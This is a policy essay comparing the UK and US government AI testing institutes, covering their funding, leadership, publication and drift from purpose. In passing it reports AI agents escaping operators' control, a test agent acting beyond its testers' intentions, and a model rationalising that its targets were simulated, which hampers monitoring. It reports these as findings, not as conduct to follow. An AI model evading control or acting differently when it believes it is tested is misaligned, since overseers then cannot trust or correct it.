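The UK institute began in April 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and the investor Ian Hogarth became its chair that June. Rishi Sunak's government turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech.

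The Biden administration placed the US institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and appointed its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, in February 2024. Kelly left a year later, soon after President Trump took office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

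The two institutes do much the same work. A company gives the staff access to a model, ideally before release. The staff set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or guiding a beginner through a laboratory procedure, and compare its results with those of human experts. They also try to get around the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. Then they tell the company what they found, so it can fix problems before the public can use the model. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

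The table compares them as they stood in November 2026.

| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Office within a government department | Office within NIST |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | About $10 million |
| Leadership | Two directors | Head of NIST, acting |
| Public reports | Continuing | Stopped |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Likely defenders | MPs from several parties, security agencies, researchers with its grants | House members from both parties, some AI companies |

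### What a statute would add

By Lewis's figures, an agency without a statute faces about twice the risk of termination, and one that has passed to a president of the other party faces about 67% more risk. Both conditions apply to the US institute. If the two effects multiply, it faces roughly 3.3 times the risk (2 × 1.67) of a statutory agency whose founding party still holds the White House.

The UK institute has no statute either, and it has also been through a change of governing party. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham now publicly credits Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. So the lack of a statute cannot by itself explain why the US institute has done so much worse.

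Congress may still establish the US institute in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June for a bill by Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also wants to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. The bill would make the institute permanent, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate funding law.

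Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" for the work the bill would assign. He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a limit on how many technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill since then. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

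A statute would make the institute harder to close, but the White House pandemic office had one and still lost all its staff. To protect the institute's work too, Congress would have to require some of it by law, such as a yearly public report.

In Britain, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that a planned law would turn the institute into a separate public body and make companies' testing agreements binding. No such law has followed. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute's work to Parliament on 7 September 2026 but did not announce that it would be established in law (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). In October he said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

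The nearest thing to a legislative plan involves a separate bill on cyber security. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider using that bill to protect hospitals and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and will look at how organisations could report serious incidents and near misses. Neither change would give the institute its own legal status. Burnham also wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill, so the institute seems unlikely to gain that status soon.

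### Access by agreement

Because the UK institute has no legal powers, it can test a model before release only if the company agrees. At Bletchley, several leading companies agreed to such testing, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet allowed it. Cooperation later improved, and by October 2026 the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the American government.

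The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs from the three largest British parties, explains the limits of voluntary agreements. They do not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to demand access and the lack of any power to halt a release.

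Voluntary access depends on companies' goodwill, which is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that stands to make a lot of money from a release has a strong reason to withhold bad news. But companies may share more with researchers who help them find flaws than with an inspector who could fine them, and since most of the leading ones are American or Chinese, they could delay a British release to avoid a compulsory British test. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A legal right of access could leave decisions about releases to a separate regulator, which would preserve some of the trust between researchers and developers.

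*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) argues that a country needs expert institutions as well as laws. It gives the example of early child labour laws, which achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with only four inspectors. The example also supports the case for legal powers, because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission. The UK institute has no equivalent right, although it has more than a hundred technical experts.

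### Money

The US institute gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The American economy is nearly eight times as large, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much relative to the size of its economy. Coefficient Giving, a private donor, grants Epoch AI about $23 million a year, more than twice the US institute's budget.

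The UK institute's larger budget helps it compete for staff by paying technical staff more than normal civil service rates. The institute also funds outside researchers. The government has committed a further £115 million to two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a team that responds to incidents involving AI agents. It is unclear how much of this the institute will receive.

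On 23 January 2026, President Trump signed the law that funds the US institute, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The statement that lawmakers attached to the law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, requires NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million may go through the institute. NIST could therefore give the institute less than $10 million without breaking the terms.

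Most proposals for 2027 would give it more.

| Proposal | $ million a year for the US institute |
|---|---|
| Current level, 2026 | Up to 10 |
| President's request for 2027 | 28 |
| House Science Committee bill, 2027–2032 | 20 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 100 |

The president's request is the most surprising, because it would increase the institute's budget while cutting NIST's heavily. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the institute's current budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the figure in lawmakers' statement. The request would raise it by 155%, to $28.0 million, while cutting NIST's total, excluding projects that members of Congress choose individually, by more than a quarter, from $1,184 million to $854 million. The money would pay for tests of AI's usefulness in cyber, chemical and biological attacks, studies of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress.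 NIST also lists spreading American AI abroad among the aims, so not all of the increase would go to safety.

The Senate had not settled the institute's funding by mid-November. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its funding bills on 12 November, six weeks into the 2027 fiscal year. The bill that covers NIST, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft for the committee to consider. A summary by the committee's Republican majority, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the president's request, but has no separate figure for the institute. Until the House and Senate agree, temporary funding normally keeps agencies near the previous year's level. In a year when AI agents have repeatedly escaped their operators' control, the institute would get about $10 million with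 temporary funding.

### Leadership

The US institute has had three heads since April 2026. The administration hired a director that month and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. A department official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Even if it was, the administration had no permanent head ready. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took on the additional role of acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but had not done so by 8 November.

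An acting head who also runs a large laboratory can keep tests running but has less time to hire specialists, negotiate with companies or resist an instruction from the White House. The institute has lost other staff too, though it is not clear how many.

The UK institute also lost a senior leader in 2026 when Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and advise the government's AI taskforce on security. This kept some of her experience in government, although she also took a part-time post at Stanford University. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, was Sunak's AI adviser when it was founded, so the institute has kept some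 people through two changes of prime minister.

Attention from political leaders probably made this easier. Burnham gave Narayan, whose post covers AI, a seat at the cabinet table. Senior officials also took an interest in the US institute, but they disagreed about who should run it.

### Freedom to publish

For most of its existence, the US institute could publish its findings. In September 2025, for example, it released a comparison that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek behind American ones in performance and security. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but ABC News independently reports that publication stopped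 and that in August members of Congress began asking why.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a detailed report to learn which model is unusually good at finding software flaws. But officials could keep dangerous details secret and still publish a summary, as the UK institute does. Without one, outside researchers cannot check the tests, and voters cannot tell whether the government knew about a danger that later caused harm.

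The UK institute published more in 2026, including some embarrassing results. In May it reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. During the summer, a test agent that staff had deliberately given internet access did things they had not intended. The institute stopped the related work, investigated and published its findings. It is now tightening its test environments and monitoring agents in real time. The case shows that an institute set up to study dangerous systems can add to the danger by running them.

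No law guarantees the UK institute's freedom to publish, so a less sympathetic minister could impose the same silence. Companies can also limit what is published. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to test its next model has good reason to accept such cuts.

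### Moving closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US institute to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time its new director lost his job. In November ABC News, citing two former officials who asked to stay anonymous, described the arrangement as informal.

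Critics see a loss of independence and fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that would embarrass the AI industry, which the administration has mostly trusted to regulate itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that such institutions should employ nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The State Department's absorption of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency is some evidence for the critics' concern.

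Others think the move gives the institute more influence. The institute has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Test results are of little use if they never reach the people who deal with AI companies. Being close to the president could also bring the institute more funding.

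Unlike the arms control merger, this would move the officials out of a department and closer to the president. But the arms control agency's director had a legal right to disagree with other departments in front of the president. Officials who work for Kratsios and Cairncross have no such right and depend on the two men to pass on their advice. The three would also leave an institute that already lacks a permanent head.

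The gain may be real as long as the president's advisers want to hear about risk. Outsiders would find it hard to verify, because the best evidence would be a company delaying or changing a release after a test, and the institute no longer publishes its tests. Because the arrangement is informal, the next advisers could end it without telling anyone, and the White House offices for pandemics show how quickly that can happen.

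The institute is also no longer the only American body with a role in AI policy. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating that policy and created a group called the Super Intelligence Force. He has also asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The force could disappear if Trump loses interest, and its existence may make the institute seem less important to Congress. But the force could also come to rely on the institute's tests, which would give the institute a powerful user for its work.

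### Who would defend them

Few people depend on either AI institute in the way that drug companies depend on BARDA's contracts.

OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. A company can gain from federal tests, because they reassure customers and may persuade politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary. But the industry's support is conditional, and the institute may quickly lose it if its tests delay a product.

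The institute's supporters in Congress also want limits on state AI laws in return. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a plan by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan to write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call reports that the institute is among those programmes. The plan could therefore give the institute a permanent legal basis while suspending protections such as California's, depending on which state laws it covers. Supporters of AI safety would have to choose between a stronger federal testing institute and the state rules that already bind companies.

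The UK institute has a wider set of defenders. The National Cyber Security Centre works with it on incidents involving AI agents, and universities receive its grants. MPs on the Commons committee called its work "invaluable" and want the government to protect its access to talent. The prime minister needs its expertise for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but that need will end with the presidency. The other reasons for support are more durable, though none of these groups has lobbied for the institute through a difficult budget round.

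### Partners in other countries

If one institute loses its specialists, institutes in other countries may keep some of the knowledge. In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union. The members agreed to share methods and run joint tests, and the United States was the first chair. In December 2025 Britain became the network's coordinator, and the members dropped "safety" from its name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

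The network can help a member catch up after a setback, because shared testing methods remain available when one government changes its policy. It cannot replace the US institute, because most leading AI companies are American and the US government has the most power over them. It also has no authority over its members' budgets.

### The four questions

The UK institute does well on expertise. It built a team of over a hundred technical experts in three years and kept the team together while public concern dipped. The US institute had a small budget from the start. It kept its tests going under three names, but departures and the search for a director have weakened it.

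The clearest evidence on the official agenda is a four-page letter that the UK institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 about AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). While "highly uncertain", they thought AI's abilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

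Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that his intervention had come from the institute and from talks with AI companies and other leaders. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, so the letter probably supported a decision he was already preparing. But it gave him a technical judgement he could quote in public, from people who do not sell AI. The principles he then proposed included independent checking of companies' safety claims, possibly by experts stationed inside their laboratories. If other governments accept that, demand for the institute's skills will grow.

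The American evidence is harder to interpret. Senior officials from the institute now report to the White House, which may give them influence over AI policy, but outsiders cannot see what advice they give or whether anyone follows it.

Neither institute has revived public attention after a quiet period. Newspapers around the world covered the UK letter, but public concern had already reached its new high in September. The US institute currently publishes nothing, so it can do little to inform the public.

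Both institutes find flaws that companies can fix before a release. It is unclear how much this has reduced the danger, because the companies decide what to fix and often keep the details private. Neither institute can stop a release. In September Trump asked leading companies to sign a voluntary safety pact based on "tremendous self-policing", but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply. The US institute would be an obvious choice to check compliance if it had the staff.

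### Why the dip proves little and the peak proves more

Both institutes survived the dip in public concern in 2024 and 2025, but it was so short and shallow that many weaker organisations would have survived it too. Governments and investors hardly lost interest in AI, so ministers had good reason to keep a few specialists who understood it. The institutes were also still new, and if they follow the pattern that Carpenter and Lewis found, their risk of being closed has yet to peak.

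Lutnick renamed the US institute in June 2025 because a new administration had different priorities. This was the biggest change to the institute in that period, and it also had little to do with the dip in concern, which had already recovered by then.

In 2026, as public concern rose to a new high, the US institute lost two directors, its freedom to publish and part of its independence. These losses are harder to reconcile with the claim that institutions keep an issue alive between peaks of attention. In its simple form, that claim treats fading attention as the main danger to a standing body, so the institute should have been safest at a peak.

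The timing is a partial defence, since the order to stop publishing and Fall's resignation both came before the September peak. The rise in concern was also largely among liberals, whom a Republican administration had less reason to fear. But the plan to move senior officials came in October, when the news was full of alarm about AI, and there was still no permanent director after months of rising alarm.

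Attention brought the institute some benefits. A House committee voted unanimously to make it permanent, OpenAI supported it, and the president's budget request would more than double its funding. But attention also made control of the institute worth fighting over. Nobody in the White House needed to manage a small Commerce Department office when few people cared about AI testing, but several senior officials wanted a say once the tests could affect which products went on sale. For a body without legal protection, a peak in attention can be more dangerous than a quiet period, and the years between peaks may be the best time to secure a statute, a fixed budget and a duty to publish.

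## Routinization, co-optation and narrowing

An institution can keep its staff and budget through a quiet period and still drift away from the danger it was founded to reduce. Critics of nuclear arms control, climate assessment and AI safety have all complained that institutions keep an issue alive by changing what it is about. If they are right, counting surviving agencies overstates how well the original issue has survived.

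### How the processes differ

Routinization means turning an urgent cause into regular procedure. Co-optation means bringing outside critics or interests into an organisation's decisions, which can change the organisation, the critics or both. Narrowing means shrinking an issue to the part an institution can measure, fund or defend politically.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should restrain, is a separate problem. Co-optation can lead to capture if the outsiders an agency brings in are the companies it regulates, but an agency can also co-opt farmers or protesters. Narrowing can happen without outside pressure, as when a budget covers one disease and not another. Ordinary compromise is also different, because people accept less than they wanted but know what they gave up and still want it. The sponsors of California's SB 53 compromised when they accepted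 a weaker law than the one the governor had vetoed. They would have lost their purpose only if they came to think that publishing safety plans was their whole aim.

The German sociologist Max Weber described the routinization of charismatic authority in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922. People grant this authority to a leader they believe has extraordinary gifts. It can't last in its pure form, because followers need to earn a living and leaders die. The followers therefore create salaried posts, rules and a way of choosing successors. Routinization is not a failure in itself, because the movement would dissolve without these arrangements.

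Robert Michels, a younger colleague of Weber's, argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that an organisation built as a means to socialism had become an end in itself. He drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, who preached revolution but had built up a large paid staff, newspapers and funds. A failed uprising would have destroyed all of it, so the leaders avoided risks. In August 1914 the party's deputies, long opposed to militarism, voted to fund the war. Fear for the organisation was probably one of their reasons, along with patriotism and fear of Russia.

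The American sociologist Robert Merton described a similar change that can happen without self-interested leaders. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that organisations train officials to follow rules strictly because reliability matters, and that officials then come to value the rules for their own sake, which he called the displacement of goals. For example, an official might know that a hospital has no masks but refuse to release usable ones because the date on the box has passed.

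### What the Tennessee Valley Authority gave up

The classic study of co-optation is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate cheap electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Private power companies fought it, and many local leaders distrusted a federal agency. TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions, an approach they called grass-roots.

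In practice, TVA handed most of its farm programme to the region's state agricultural colleges. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. In return, TVA gained allies who defended it in the valley and in Congress, and so protected its electricity programme.

The bargain led TVA's agricultural staff to side with the colleges against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers. TVA also stopped buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public use, because its new allies disliked government ownership of land.

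Selznick called this informal co-optation, because TVA shared real power with a group strong enough to threaten it. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders seats and titles but little power, mainly to look legitimate or to spread the work. He thought many of the local committees TVA set up were of this kind.

TVA still exists, and the electricity programme it protected became most of its work. In 1959 it spent $186.7 million on running that programme and $28.7 million on everything else. Whether the bargain saved TVA is less certain. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines Selznick's study, explains TVA's early development through New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If open conflict mattered that much, TVA's farm policy may have been less of a trade than Selznick thought.

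### Arms control and the charge of co-optation

Some of the scientists who campaigned for international control of the atomic bomb after 1945 later advised governments on how to make deterrence stable. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal, who led her country's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks from 1962 to 1973, considered this kind of arms control a poor substitute for disarmament. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she argued that the United States and the Soviet Union used negotiations to manage their rivalry while both kept building weapons. Consistent with her argument, the world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads.

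The arms controllers could reply that they had never promised fewer weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) listed the aims of arms control as making war less likely, limiting the damage if it came, and reducing the cost of preparing for it. Schelling also thought that complete disarmament could be dangerous. If two countries have promised to keep no warheads, 20 hidden ones could decide a war, and each side would have reason to fear that the other had them. Hiding 20 more gains a government almost nothing when each side already has 1,000.

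Myrdal therefore disagreed with strategists like Schelling mostly about aims, and they had not drifted from theirs. Her charge better fits the scientists who began by demanding control of the bomb and ended up advising on how many missiles were enough. Even they kept some influence by staying close to governments. The stockpile has since fallen to about 12,000 warheads, partly through treaties that arms-control specialists helped design and verify. The end of the Cold War did more to bring about the cuts, but when leaders wanted them, the specialists knew how to write and check an agreement.

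### Climate assessment and caution as a routine

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) reviewed comparisons of past projections with what happened and found that climate scientists had tended to understate the danger, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Sceptics have long accused scientists of exaggerating it to win publicity and research money. The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. The panel's first report, from 1990, had overestimated warming, but its later reports were mostly accurate or too low.

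They trace it mainly to scientists' norms of restraint, under which an alarming conclusion needs more evidence than a mild one. Critics also punish scientists more for overstating a risk than for understating it. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. A warm end to the winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would not put out another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe Arctic ozone loss occurred in 2011.

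The IPCC's own procedures mattered more in its 2007 report. New observations had shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC could have used the models with warnings, given several rough estimates, or presented its figure as a probable minimum. Instead, it left out future changes in ice flow, which it could not calculate reliably, and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists gave estimates as high as two metres.

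Although several of the report's authors defended this as the best judgement available at the time, it still shows how routinization can weaken a warning. A rule that favours what accepted methods can calculate makes most of a report more trustworthy, but here it left out the process that worried some specialists most. Brysse and colleagues suspect that scientists are more cautious when they write a joint assessment than when they work alone.

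Their evidence for a general bias is thinner, because it rests on a handful of comparisons that covered short periods and partly used the same data. Later checks have been more favourable to the projections. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 temperature projections from 1970 to 2007, some of them the IPCC's, with actual warming. Ten were consistent with it, rising to 14 after adjustment for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) found that the panel's mid-1990s projection of about 8 centimetres of sea-level rise over 30 years was close to the actual 9, although it had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets. A climate scientist who reviewed a newspaper article for the fact-checking site Science Feedback also rejected the article's claim that his field had got the pace of change badly wrong.

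The caution therefore seems to affect poorly understood and possibly sudden changes more than average warming. The panel addressed the gap in its 2021 report, warning that it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. By then, coastal planners who relied on the headline range had gone fourteen years without that warning.

### Pandemic preparedness and bioterrorism

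After the anthrax letters of 2001, American preparedness gave priority to deliberate attacks. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter about the effect on research. By their count, the NIH institute that studies infectious diseases increased its grants for work on the microbes most likely to serve as weapons from 33 between 1996 and 2000 to 497 between 2001 and early 2005, while its grants for work on other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457. NIH's leaders replied that Congress had added the biodefence money rather than taking it from other research, and that the work would also help against natural diseases.

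The emphasis lasted in the national stockpile. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had used nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget for most of the previous decade, while the government failed to replace its masks. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so it could not have caused a pandemic. But an attack had just happened, members of Congress could defend the spending as national security, and a manufacturer had a vaccine to sell.

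Some of what the government paid for this way was useful against other dangers. Laboratories could test for new viruses, and BARDA's contracting staff could buy any vaccine, but the anthrax vaccine protected only against anthrax. Narrowing does less harm when the money goes into people and equipment that can switch to another threat.

### Whether "security" crowds out loss of control

The published plans of the British government's AI institute, UK AISI, still include work on loss of control, which some observers feared would be dropped after the government renamed the institute and ended its work on bias. The institute lists six priority risks: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The entry on autonomous systems covers AI that escalates out of control or does harm without meaningful human oversight. The institute's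 research areas include alignment, control, and whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

A few months after the renaming, the institute's alignment team said its purpose was to reduce risks from AI systems that pursue harmful actions outside human control. UK AISI added that no known technical method would be reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. Bhatti's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* made the opposite complaint, that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks and should have promoted the use of AI instead.

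Research agendas show what an institute intends to study, but not how many people work on each subject. Still, one of the UK institute's security tests has already led to work on loss of control. After an AI agent misbehaved in a cyber evaluation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated why in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated, and that models from other companies did similar things. They warned that such reasoning could make AI systems harder to monitor.

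The narrowing is clearer in the United States. When the Commerce Department renamed its AI institute in 2025, it told the staff to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. That criterion makes work on loss of control harder to justify, because nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe in advance. The institute's 2027 budget request has a similar emphasis.

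Loss of control still features in international plans and in legislation. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of international research priorities, has a section on assessing it and a chapter on control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points to several recent legal frameworks that address it, including SB 53 and a Senate bill. But loss of control is harder to measure than hacking ability. In a cyber test, the agent either breaks into the practice network or fails, whereas no test shows as clearly whether a system would resist human control. Needham and colleagues (2025) also found that leading models could often tell a test from real use.

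Even tests with "safety" in the name may measure general ability instead. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, models did better simply because they were more capable or had been trained with more computing power. A company could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. These results apply to the benchmarks and models of 2024, and today's tests of how agents behave are quite different. But it is still useful to check, as Ren and colleagues proposed, whether a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, because if it does, a funder who rewards that score will pay for capability.

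### AI companies as employers of safety researchers

AI companies now employ many of the specialists whom donors supported when AI risk got little public attention. The companies' income does not depend on public worry about AI risk, so in principle they could keep paying these specialists even if attention stayed low for a long time. The specialists gain access to unreleased models and lend the company some of their credibility. In Selznick's terms, this is informal co-optation if the specialists can stop a model, and formal co-optation if they can only advise.

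In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set safeguards for each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial had finished. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. An executive told *TIME*, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors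 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It now publishes safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also promised risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

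This looks like a compromise by the definition above, because the company said openly what it was giving up and still recommends stricter rules for everyone. But unlike the rule they replaced, the company's new goals cannot stop its work.

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement against Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN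 #86*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out the company's case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

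Some evidence supports his account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish safety frameworks. But rivals may also copy a weaker promise.

Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage from Amodei's essay in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wants laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument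 that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The timing of Anthropic's decisions makes it doubtful that a company can keep the issue alive when public attention is low. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and in November, when public alarm was near its height, it chose to pause. One company in one year is weak evidence, and its newest models may also have given it more reason to worry. Still, people who expect companies to stay careful without public attention cannot yet point to an example.

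### Survival, access and concerns that should fade

People who run these institutions can answer that narrowing helps them survive. A body with a limited task has fewer enemies, and companies are more willing to show unreleased models to testers than to campaigners. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release, but warn that its access is under threat. However, a narrow remit does not always protect an institution. The US institute confined itself largely to national security and still lost its directors and its freedom to publish.

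Other critics worry that institutions keep concerns alive after they should have faded. An American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, helped pay for the polio vaccine that came into use in 1955. With its main task nearly done, it turned to birth defects in 1958, and it still exists as the March of Dimes. The change did no obvious harm, because the foundation openly chose a new problem instead of continuing to frighten parents about polio.

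A body whose whole budget depends on one danger has a reason to keep that danger looking large. The climate record shows that experts don't always give in to this motive, but it is only partly reassuring, because most IPCC authors are volunteers with other jobs. Staff at an AI institute would have more to lose if AI turned out to be safe.

### Telling specialisation from loss of purpose

An outsider can look for the following signs.

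| What to check | Useful specialisation | Loss of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The part left out | Another body has staff and money for it | Nobody works on it, and reports stop mentioning it |
| New evidence of danger | Staff or money move towards it | Work goes on as planned |
| Measures of success | Results that could show failure | Reports issued and tests run |
| Unwelcome findings | Staff publish them | Managers, ministers or companies hold them back |
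| Costly decisions | The body has delayed or refused something its backers wanted | Its findings have never got in anyone's way |
| Good news | Staff can say what would let them do less | Every success becomes a reason for the same budget |

The UK institute does well on new evidence and unwelcome findings, since it investigated its own failed test and published the results. The US institute does badly on publication, so most of the other signs are impossible to check. Anthropic's delay counts as a costly decision, but the company chose its length and can end it without anyone's approval.

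No single sign is enough to judge an institution, because a body may publish embarrassing results about minor risks while ignoring a major one, and a body that works in secret may do excellent work. Outsiders also need information that the institution does not control. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by firms they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, so that an auditor who reported bad news would not depend on the same company for its next job.
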